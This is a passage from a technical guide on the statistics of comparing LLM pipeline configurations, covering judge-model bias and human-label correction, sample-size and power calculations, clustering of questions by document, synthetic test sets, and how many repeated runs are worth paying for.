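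*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger reversal with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points behind), and a second judge put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A second judge can therefore reveal a problem, but its agreement with the first doesn't show that the result is correct.

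If the team knows s and c, it can solve the formula for p. The corrected accuracy is (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1), where m is the measured score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in s and c. The correction removes B's false lead, giving (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70 = 70% for A and, with B's own specificity, (0.75 − 0.40)/0.50 = 70% for B.

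The labels used to correct a configuration's score should come from that configuration's own answers. If a team measured s and c only on A's answers and used them for both configurations, B's corrected accuracy would be (0.75 − 0.20)/0.70 = 79%, and the false lead would grow from 6 points to nearly 9. Fiedler saw the same effect in the biology test, where correcting with shared error rates moved the Mistral judge's estimate from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind.

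### Averaging over several judges

Judges' mistakes partly cancel if they differ from one judge to another. Messing measured how much there is to gain on the safety benchmark, where each of the 141 items is a prompt together with one model's response. Three judges graded every item under five wordings of the instructions, with repeated gradings. The variance of the average score had these sources:

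| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge: judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge: a rewording affects judges differently | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The wording of the instructions had almost no effect when averaged over the judges, but it shifted individual judges' grades in different directions, so a team should test its reworded rubric on each judge it might use. Chance variation between repeated gradings contributed less than 0.5%, though the design had already averaged over many gradings.

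The usual standard error leaves out the uncertainty that the judge adds. In the safety data and in a test of political annotation, Messing found it to be 53% to 70% smaller than the full standard error. Using three judges and three wordings cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five wordings and three judges eight times each cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

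These figures describe one system's score. Judge error affects a comparison less, because if the same judge grades A and B, its general strictness, which accounts for most of the 43.8%, cancels out of the difference. Disagreements about particular responses don't cancel, because A and B give different responses. Messing's model also has no separate term for a judge that favors one system, which is the error that matters most in a comparison.

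Averaging can still improve individual verdicts. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human choice from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated each response. When judges picked the better response directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

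Teams often check a judge against human ratings on a small sample and, if agreement is high, use its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo tested this practice in September 2026 by simulating comparisons in which the configurations were equally good but the judge was biased. A statistical test at the usual threshold should falsely report a difference in 5% of such cases. On rating scales, for most measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often label "almost perfect". The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

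The likely reason is that a judge can agree closely with people and still favor one configuration. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points, on a scale of 1 to 5, to every answer from B. If its other errors are large, they hide the extra 0.2, and the test finds no difference. If its other errors are small, it agrees closely with people about which answers are good and bad, and the test reports the 0.2 as a real difference. In simulations without bias, the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, so high agreement is not harmful in itself.

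For pass-or-fail grades, the risk does fall as agreement rises, but not far enough. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In simulations with strong bias, Arawjo still found a false-positive rate of about 37% at a κ of 0.81.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which trained raters and six judges from six providers graded 860 student essays on four topics. The raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics. The judges' average agreed with the human ratings at a κ of 0.66, usually called "substantial", yet a test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance if the topics were equal). Averaging the six judges had not removed their bias, which made scores 0.15 points too high on one topic and 0.06 too low on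 another.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human grades to correct a judge's average grade. The judge grades every answer, and people grade a random subset. The team calculates the average of the human grade minus the judge's grade on that subset, then adds it to the judge's overall average.

Suppose the handbook team has 400 real questions from staff, too many to grade by hand. The judge grades both configurations' answers to all of them. The team draws 40 of these questions at random, and people grade both answers to each without knowing which configuration produced them.

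| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on all 400 | 69% | 75% |
| Judge's passes among the 40 | 27 | 30 |
| People's passes among the 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Correction | +1/40 = +2.5 points | −2/40 = −5 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 71.5% | 70% |

The correction eliminates B's 6-point lead. The team didn't need to know why the judge favored B, but the judge's errors on the 40 questions must be representative of its errors on the other 360, so the subset must be random. If the team picks questions that look interesting, the correction may not apply to the rest.

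The correction has its own uncertainty. With n answers graded by the judge and k of them also graded by people, the variance of the corrected accuracy is

p(1 − p)/n + v(1/k − 1/n),

where v is the variance of the human grade minus the judge's grade. Suppose that among the 40 questions the judge wrongly rejected three answers from each configuration, and wrongly accepted two from A and five from B. Then v is 0.124 for A and 0.198 for B, and the standard errors are 5.8 and 7.0 points. Using the 40 human grades alone would give 7.2. The judge helps with A and hardly at all with B. If the errors on A and B are unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is about 18 points either way. So 40 labels removed a false lead of 6 points, but they could not have confirmed a real one.

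A refinement known as PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. The estimate is the human average on the subset, plus a weight λ times the difference between the judge's average on all answers and its average on the subset. At λ = 1 this is the calculation in the table, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Arawjo uses a formula for how many human labels the result is worth:

k / (1 − ρ²(1 − k/n)),

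where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the people's grades. In the example ρ² is 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B, so the 40 labels are worth about 73 for A and 52 for B. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. Good judges can clear that bar. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge using the RAGAS method had a correlation above 0.77 with each of two experts on 50 answers, which is a ρ² of about 0.6. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.96.

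Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) made early use of the method in *ARES* to rank retrieval systems. They trained small judge models on synthetic questions and corrected them with 300 human labels. For each of six datasets, they built nine artificial systems with true success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points, and ranked them on two metrics. The correction improved the judge's ranking in eight of the twelve cases and left it unchanged in four. On average, the corrected ranking was also better than one based on 150 human labels per system. That alternative used 1,350 labels in all, so the paper reports 78% fewer annotations.

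That saving depends on using one set of labels for all nine systems. The artificial systems were mixtures of the same kinds of right and wrong examples, so the judge's error rates should have been nearly the same for each. Fiedler's biology result suggests that this may not hold for real configurations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested real retrieval systems, and their intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. But the intervals were 6 to 7 points wide on average, too wide to separate configurations a point or two apart. Without retraining, their judges ranked systems poorly when the task changed to other languages or to computer code.

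The method's main weakness is that it is unreliable with few labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 labels and found that they needed at least 150. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per configuration and gives no results below 15, because with very few labels the corrected estimate can be worse than the human grades alone. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labeled answers, the correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, even though the judge surely makes some mistakes. To avoid this with pass-or-fail grades, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers per configuration, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected. The correction will also understate the judge's errors if the team uses the labeled answers to improve the judge's prompt.

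A poor judge remains a problem even with correction. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points when the true value was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

The method is worthwhile when the judge grades many more answers than people can. Two configurations tested on 50 handbook questions produce only 100 answers, and people can grade them all in random order with the configuration names hidden. That takes less work than validating a judge, and the same grades can be used to check a judge later, when the test set grows.

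## Choosing the number of test questions

A team should decide how many questions it needs before writing them, starting from the smallest difference that would change its decision. Suppose configuration B costs more to run than A, and the handbook team would switch only for a gain of at least 5 percentage points. Its test then needs enough questions to distinguish a 5-point gain from no gain.

Such a test may show a difference even when A and B are equally good. The significance level is the probability of this error, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The test may also miss a difference when B is better. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test detects at the target power.

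These two percentages determine the number of questions. The team subtracts A's score from B's on each question and averages the results. At the 5% level, it declares a difference if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would exceed that threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. So the true difference, δ, must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the paired difference across questions. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(V/n) for n gives

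n = 7.84 × V/δ².

As with the width of an interval, halving δ takes four times as many questions.

### Why the discordance rate matters

With right-or-wrong scores, the paired difference is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one configuration gets right (discordant questions). The average squared difference is d, so the variance V is d − δ². If d is 20% and B's true lead δ is 10 points, V is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the team needs 7.84 × 0.19/0.01 = 149 questions.

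| Discordant questions | To find 10 points | To find 5 points | To find 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 110 | 460 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 150 | 620 | 1,730 |
| 30% | 230 | 930 | 2,610 |

Only discordant questions, which one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong, affect the lead. The fewer there are, the less the lead varies by chance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 2-point improvement on a 500-question test. If the two models have the same outcome on 90% of the questions, the power, or chance of detecting the improvement, is only about 25%. If they agree on 97.5%, 500 questions give enough power.

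With 50 questions and 20% discordance, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 16.5 points. With an exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, the minimum is 17 or 18 points. The handbook team measured a 6-point difference. If that is B's true lead, the team would need about 430 questions to detect it reliably. With 50 questions, an exact test would detect it less than one time in ten.

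### Getting the discordance rate from a pilot

The team's first 50 questions can serve as a pilot. Suppose A and B disagreed on nine of them, with B right on six and A right on three. At this 18% discordance rate, the team would need about 560 questions to detect a 5-point difference. But nine out of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 31%, which would require between 310 and 960 questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before commissioning an evaluation and adding a margin for the pilot's own uncertainty. Here, the team could reasonably plan for 25% discordance, which would require about 780 questions.

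Larger pilots give much better estimates of how often two models agree. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with thousands of questions, Card and colleagues compared each pair of models' agreement rate on the development set with its rate on the test set. Across 144 models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.99.

A team without a pilot can estimate how often two configurations will disagree from the correlation between their scores. If both are right 80% of the time and the correlation is r, they disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − r) of the questions. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reports for leading models give disagreement rates of 10% to 22%. Two versions of one pipeline may agree more often than two different models, but run variance limits how much. With the run variance measured earlier, two runs of A would disagree on about 12% of the questions.

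General-purpose power calculators are easy to misuse when both models answer the same questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tried five formulas and tools on models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The correct number of questions is 1,028, but three of the five give 736, which is the size of *each* of two separate groups. A user who multiplies 736 by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number.

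The pilot should supply V and not δ, which depends on what a gain is worth to the team.

### How published comparisons measure up

Card and colleagues brought this kind of calculation to wide attention in language-model research. They applied it to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and compared each test's minimum detectable difference with the average improvement that papers had claimed on it. On the three smallest tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable difference. One of these tests had 147 questions and could detect differences of about 5.3 points or more, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. Another had 1,725 questions and a minimum detectable difference of 1.6 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate power.

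Miller later gave a sample-size formula for paired comparisons, with separate terms for question variance and run variance. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example has no run variance because it scores each question by the model's probability of answering correctly. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, the same assumptions require about 3,900 questions.

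The problem persists in newer measurements. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between open models on four benchmarks and found that 11 had too few questions for 80% power at the observed gap. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were also too small to detect with 80% power. The tests were too small to reliably establish differences of that size, though the rankings may still be correct.

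New leaders on leaderboards often win by even smaller margins. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, according to Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) in *SOTA or Luck?*. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. Even if the old and new leaders had the same results on the other 496 tasks, this difference would not be significant at the 5% level, because when two equally good systems differ on four tasks, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them solves all four and the other solves none.

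When a judge scores the answers, adding questions reduces the minimum detectable difference only up to a point, because it can't remove the judge's bias toward particular systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had a panel of nine judges score the answers of about 40 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. With a single judge and the panel's typical level of disagreement, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four question sets, and it would still range from 0.40 to 1.09 with unlimited questions. The median of 60 improvements taken from published papers was 0.28. Anand's threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which gives only 50% power, and the minimum differences for 80% power would be about 1.4 times as large. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, and the minimum differences were smaller with current models only.

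### What low power does to wins

An underpowered test misses most real improvements. Those it detects look larger than they are, because a small true difference reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured difference.

In an exact test on 50 questions, the smallest significant lead is six questions, or 12 points, which occurs when the two configurations differ on six questions and B wins all of them. If B's true lead is 6 points, every significant result in its favor overstates that lead by a factor of at least two. If the true lead is 2 points, the factor is at least six, and about one in six significant results favors the worse configuration.

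In Card and colleagues' 500-question example, significant results overstate the true 2-point improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Gelman and Carlin, a study with 6% power. Its significant results were 9.7 times the true effect on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

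An inflated result can also make the follow-up study too small. The same guide describes a researcher who finds that a drug cuts a risk by 35%, when the true figure is 8%, and plans a confirmatory trial with far too few patients. A handbook team that measured a 12-point lead would calculate that about 100 new questions were enough to confirm it, but a true lead of 6 points needs 430. The second test would probably fail to confirm the lead, and the team might wrongly conclude that B was no better.

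A non-significant result from a small test is weak evidence that two configurations are equal. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording a prompt affects judges, first tested three judges and reported no effect on factuality judgments. That conclusion no longer held when the study expanded to 24 judges. On three of the study's four tasks, roughly half the individual comparisons could not have detected an effect as large as the one they showed.

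### Several questions from one document

Like the standard error, the sample-size formula assumes independent questions, but test writers often write several questions about the same document. If B's 500-character passages cut a table of leave entitlements in half, B may miss every question about that table while A gets them all right, in which case ten such questions provide little more information than one.

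The loss is simple to calculate if every document has m questions and the paired differences within a document have correlation ρ. The sum of m independent differences has variance mV. Correlation adds m(m − 1) terms of size ρV, so the variance becomes mV × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

is the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For 100 questions from 10 documents with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so they are worth about 36 independent questions. Writing two questions about each of 50 documents would make the same 100 worth 83.

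Adding more questions about the same documents soon adds little precision. A thousand questions from those 10 documents give the same precision as 48 independent ones, and the limit for any number of questions is 10/0.2 = 50.

Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error of a single model's score. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, accounting for clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that gives a design effect of 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which has many questions per reading passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, for a design effect of 9.3.

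In a comparison, part of this cancels out because a difficult document is difficult for both configurations. The relevant ρ is the correlation of the paired differences, which can be much lower. Kotawala measured it across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and found a median of only 0.001. But with about 859 questions per subject, even a small correlation can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Two neighboring models were 6.6 points apart, mostly because of particular subjects, and had a ρ of 0.036. Establishing that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, which is more than the test contains.

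Once the team has the results, it can use the clustered standard error, which doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ. To calculate it, the team subtracts the overall average from each question's paired difference and adds up the results within each document. It then squares these document totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n.

Suppose a test has 10 questions on each of 10 documents, and B wins 15 of the discordant questions while A wins 5. B leads by 10 points, with an ordinary standard error of √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. B's net wins by document are 5, 4, 3, five zeros and two of −1, for an average of 1. The differences from that average are 4, 3, 2, five of −1 and two of −2, and their squares add up to 42. The standard error clustered by document is therefore √42/100, or 6.5 points. This widens the 95% interval from between 1 and 19 points to between −3 and 23,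 so B's lead is no longer significant.

Ten documents are too few for this formula to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were too narrow on small test sets, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. A team should therefore spread its questions over more documents where it can.

### Enlarging a test set with synthetic questions

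A language model can write 620 test questions from a handbook in minutes, but the number of documents still limits how much information those questions provide. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) usually generated 100 questions from 20 documents, five from each. If ρ were 0.2, those 100 questions would provide about as much information as 56 independent ones.

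Rewriting existing questions has the same limit. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark consists of 5,000 mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in 100 originals. Its developers reported that models consistently did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, treating all versions of a problem as one group, and found a significant change in only 8.

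Synthetic questions may also favor a different configuration than users' questions would. Van Elburg and colleagues compared system rankings based on synthetic questions with rankings based on human-written ones, using four datasets. The rankings agreed fairly well when the systems were four retrieval settings but often disagreed when they were different generator models. The synthetic questions were also consistently easier. These results are only rough indications because each ranking included just four or five systems.

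Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, give a more detailed example from a university chatbot. They had 1,851 synthetic questions and 322 real ones from students. The collection had a page that answered 165 of the real questions. On the synthetic questions, a retriever that combined keyword and vector search found the right page 89.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for vector search alone. On those 165 real questions, it scored 52.7%, compared with 54.5% for vector search alone, and took 1.7 times as long. If the two retrievers disagreed on 10% of these questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +3 points, so the combined retriever could still be slightly better. The drop from synthetic to real questions is far too large to be noise, and the size of the synthetic set doesn't explain it. In 1,000 random subsets of 165 synthetic questions, the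 combined retriever never scored below 82%.

Synthetic questions are useful for finding pages that a retriever can't reach and for testing the evaluation code. But 100 real questions on varied topics are probably more useful for choosing a configuration than 1,000 synthetic ones generated from a few documents.

### When more questions cost too much

Some teams can't simply add questions. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, has only about 300 problems and took more than 60 mathematicians to develop. The legal test set described earlier cost about $4,000 per contract, so going from 50 to 620 items would cost over $2 million. With only 50 questions, a team has to get more information from each one to improve precision, or limit itself to detecting larger differences.

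Giving partial credit is often the easiest way to reduce the number of questions needed. For example, when a complete answer about parental leave contains four facts, the team can score the share that each configuration gets right. If this reduces the standard deviation of the paired difference from 0.44 to 0.25, finding a 5-point difference takes about 200 questions instead of 620. But the team will need just as many questions as before if the difference between the configurations shrinks in the same proportion as the standard deviation. A 5-point gain in partial credit may also be worth less to users than a 5-point gain in fully correct answers.

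Using harder or more discriminating questions can also reduce the number needed. Suppose B leads by 5 points and the configurations disagree on 20% of ordinary questions, but on the harder half of them they disagree on 40% and B leads by 10 points. Testing only on hard questions then takes about 310 questions instead of 620. In a pilot with 15 systems, Anand kept the questions that best separated the systems, which increased the variance between systems more than a hundredfold. The pilot was small and its two question sets differed in size, so the exact factor is unreliable.

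A lead on hard questions is larger than the lead users will see. B's 10-point lead is only 5 points overall if the configurations perform equally on the easy half, which the team should check. The team should also choose the hard questions using other systems, or using old runs whose scores it then discards. If it keeps questions because B happened to win them and then counts the same answers, luck will inflate B's score.

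A team that relies on a judge can also have it pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In Anand's experiments, this nearly eliminated the judges' individual preferences for particular systems, and one judge was enough. But an answer won 8.6 points more often when shown first than when shown second, so the judge needs to see every pair in both orders.

Otherwise, the team can aim for a larger difference. With 150 questions and 20% discordance, it can reliably detect a 10-point difference, so it makes sense to test changes that could plausibly gain that much, such as a new retriever or a stronger model, and to choose the passage length by cost. Anthropic notes that a power calculation may show that a test isn't worth running. Before giving up on a smaller difference, the team should check how much of V is run variance, which it can reduce by repeating runs.

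## Deciding how often to repeat the full test set

Running A and B a second time on the same 50 handbook questions takes some computing, but nobody has to write new questions. The second run reduces only run variance, so its value depends on how much of V, the variance of the paired difference, is run variance.

A single run can't show whether two configurations disagree consistently or at random. Suppose A and B disagree on 20% of the questions. A may always be right and B always wrong on 10% of the questions, with the reverse on another 10%. Alternatively, each configuration may independently have an even chance of being right on 40% of the questions, so that they disagree on about half of those. One run looks much the same in both cases. If the disagreements are stable, a rerun reproduces the earlier result and adds nothing. If they are random, B's average lead on each question shrinks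 toward zero as runs accumulate, and the team learns that the two configurations are equally good on these questions.

### What repeats can reduce

Let dᵢ be B's average lead over A on question i across an unlimited number of runs. It is 1 if B is always right and A always wrong, and 0 if both are right equally often. In a single run, the measured difference on question i is dᵢ plus a random error. The average variance of that error is the run variance, σ_r², and averaging K independent runs divides it by K. The leads dᵢ also vary from question to question, and their variance is the question variance, σ_q². Rerunning a question leaves its dᵢ unchanged, so K has no effect on σ_q². The two kinds of variation are unrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n questions divides the sum by n. The variance of the average paired difference is

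(σ_q² + σ_r²/K)/n.

With one run, V in the sample-size formula equals σ_q² + σ_r². Adding questions reduces how much both terms contribute to the variance of the estimate, while adding runs reduces only the contribution of σ_r².

Suppose V is 0.20 on a test of 50 questions. The table gives the standard error of B's lead, in percentage points, for two ways of dividing that variance.

| Runs of each configuration (K) | Mostly run noise (σ_q² = 0.04, σ_r² = 0.16) | Mostly question noise (σ_q² = 0.16, σ_r² = 0.04) |
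|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 5.7 |

Five runs require five times as many answers as one run. They lower the minimum detectable difference from about 18 points to 11 if run noise dominates, but only to 16 if question noise dominates.

For the same number of answers, new questions reduce the standard error more than repeats do. Running 500 questions once takes as many calls as running 50 questions ten times, but the standard error is 2.0 points in both columns instead of 3.3 or 5.7. For a fixed total of T = nK passes, the variance is (Kσ_q² + σ_r²)/T, which rises with K unless σ_q² is zero. Repeats make sense because writing a good, independent question usually costs much more than answering an existing one again.

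### Splitting the variance

The team can already estimate σ_r² from repeated runs. To estimate σ_q², it averages each question's paired difference over the K runs, calculates the variance of those n averages, and subtracts σ_r²/K, the part due to run noise.

Configuration A's run variance was 0.058. If B's is the same, σ_r² is the sum of the two, 0.116. Suppose that after five runs of each, the variance of the 50 averaged differences is 0.083. Then σ_q² is 0.083 − 0.116/5 = 0.060, and about two thirds of V is run noise. The standard error of B's lead is √(0.083/50) = 4.1 points, compared with 5.9 for a single run. This calculation uses the full 0.083 because the run noise that remains after five runs belongs in the standard error.

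Skipping the subtraction can make the estimate of σ_q² much too high. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. Without the subtraction, estimates from five answers per problem had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding questions doesn't remove the upward bias because it affects every question in the same way.

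With these variances, detecting a true lead of 6 points takes about 380 questions run once or 180 questions run five times. The smaller test needs more than twice as many answers, but the team has to write 200 fewer questions.

### Why studies disagree about repeats

In comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that run noise is usually larger than question noise. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what a team can gain from this. For two models that are each right about half the time, the noise is roughly as follows:

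| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing the two models' scores on each test item cancels the noise from differences in item difficulty that affect both models, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between runs. Each method leaves the other source of noise in place, so the large gain comes only from using both.

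On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from runs, so σ_q² was less than a quarter of σ_r², as in the run-noise column above. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from runs. Averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the ratio of the difference to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5, close to the 3.6 expected from the variance formula for five repeats.

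Wang also offers a rule of thumb for the total noise with one run of each system:

SE[A − B] ≈ SE[A].

Under this rule, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one system's accuracy. For 50 questions at 80% accuracy that is 5.7 points, close to the 5.9 that the handbook team calculated. If the two systems' scores were uncorrelated, it would be √2 times as large, or 8.0 points, so using the rule means assuming a correlation of about 0.5. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests where models are close to guessing, and Wang checked it only on tests of correctness. It gives only the total standard error, so a team can't use it to judge whether repeats will help.

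Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and ran each model five times with each of two prompts. The site's checker graded all 15,840 answers. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

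Messing's results are even less favorable to repeats. Using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing compared ways of estimating a model's accuracy with a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions until the pool of 200 ran out and then tried other wordings of the prompt. If repeats added no information, using a third as many questions would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7, which is near the lower end of that range. Rewording helps teams that want a result independent of the exact prompt, but a team that will deploy one particular prompt has no reason to average over others.

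Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study measured. Zhou and colleagues' 14% and Messing's experiment concern the score of one model, while Wang's main results concern the difference between two. Wang's published data include both for SWE-bench Verified:

| Source and test | What it measures | Share of variance from questions | Most that repeats can cut the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
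| Zhou and colleagues, LeetCode | One model's score | 74% | 14% |
| Wang, SWE-bench Verified | One model's score | 67% | 18% |
| Wang, SWE-bench Verified | Difference between two models | 1% | 88% |
| Wang, MATH500 | Difference between two models | Under 20% | Over 55% |

The two studies nearly agree for single scores. When Wang takes the difference between two models' scores, question noise falls from 1.8 points to 0.22, because tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other. The noise may cancel more than usual here, since many of the 150 systems in the data could be closely related. It would probably cancel less between two unrelated pipelines.

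Zhou and colleagues' measurements also suggest that pairing makes a large difference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had run variances of 0.055 and 0.041, so σ_r² for a comparison between them is 0.096. Their question variances were 0.188 and 0.203, but the part they share cancels in a paired comparison. If the two models' success rates on individual problems have a correlation above about 0.75, σ_q² is smaller than σ_r².

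The imbalance is probably larger for two prompts given to the same model. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their design could detect a difference of about 5 points between prompts with 80% power, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. With five runs and typical run variances, σ_q² would be only about 0.01, compared with about 0.10 for σ_r². This calculation is rough because it uses a rounded figure, but even a large error would leave σ_r² well above σ_q². Pipeline teams often compare prompts on the same model, so the 14% limit could badly mislead them.

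The benefit of repeated runs doesn't depend only on pairing. Miller gives an example of a single score on a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, unlimited runs would cut it by only a quarter. Both figures are for single scores, so the difference must come from the questions and settings. On average, the models in that study got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the LeetCode problems, which left little for repeats to average, and the temperature was only 0.3. Temperature matters in paired comparisons too, since the choice of questions contributed more noise than the randomness between runs in Wang's CRUXEval data at 0.2.

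Many agent tests show a similar pattern, with most tasks either solved every time or failed every time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time. A stronger agent, GPT-6 Astra, varied even less in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran it five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none on six, and it failed once on each of the other two. The average run variance is therefore only 0.008, and the score varies between runs by about 1.3 points, which is less than one task. For a system this consistent, money is better spent on more tasks than on repeated runs.

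### How many runs are worth paying for

Zhou and colleagues call the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance of a score its variance ceiling. For a comparison, it is

(σ_q² + σ_r²)/σ_q² = 1 + σ_r²/σ_q².

The ceiling is 5 in the run-noise column above and 1.25 in the question-noise column. For the handbook comparison it is 2.9, so unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by about 40%. For single scores, Zhou and colleagues measured ceilings between 1.05 and 1.71, with a median of 1.34.

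The best number of runs also depends on prices. Let c_q be the cost of writing a question and c_r the cost of running and scoring both configurations on it once. A budget then pays for n questions at c_q + Kc_r each, and the variance is smallest when

K = √(σ_r²c_q/(σ_q²c_r)).

This is Zhou and colleagues' formula with the variances of a paired difference in place of those of a single score. Suppose a question costs $10 to write and check, and one run of both configurations on it costs 10 cents. The formula gives 20 runs if run noise dominates and 5 if question noise dominates. With $1,000, the team could choose among these designs:

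| Runs (K) | Questions | Standard error, mostly run noise | Standard error, mostly question noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 95 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 90 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 83 | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |

Five runs are a good choice in both columns, even though the calculated optimum in one of them is 20. Zhou and colleagues also found that small departures from the optimum lose little precision. On their benchmark, five runs are optimal when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. Five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% compared with the optimum if problems cost ten times more, and by 9% if they cost ten times less. A single run is best when a problem costs less than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, which may be the case for a team with thousands of logged user questions and an automatic metric.

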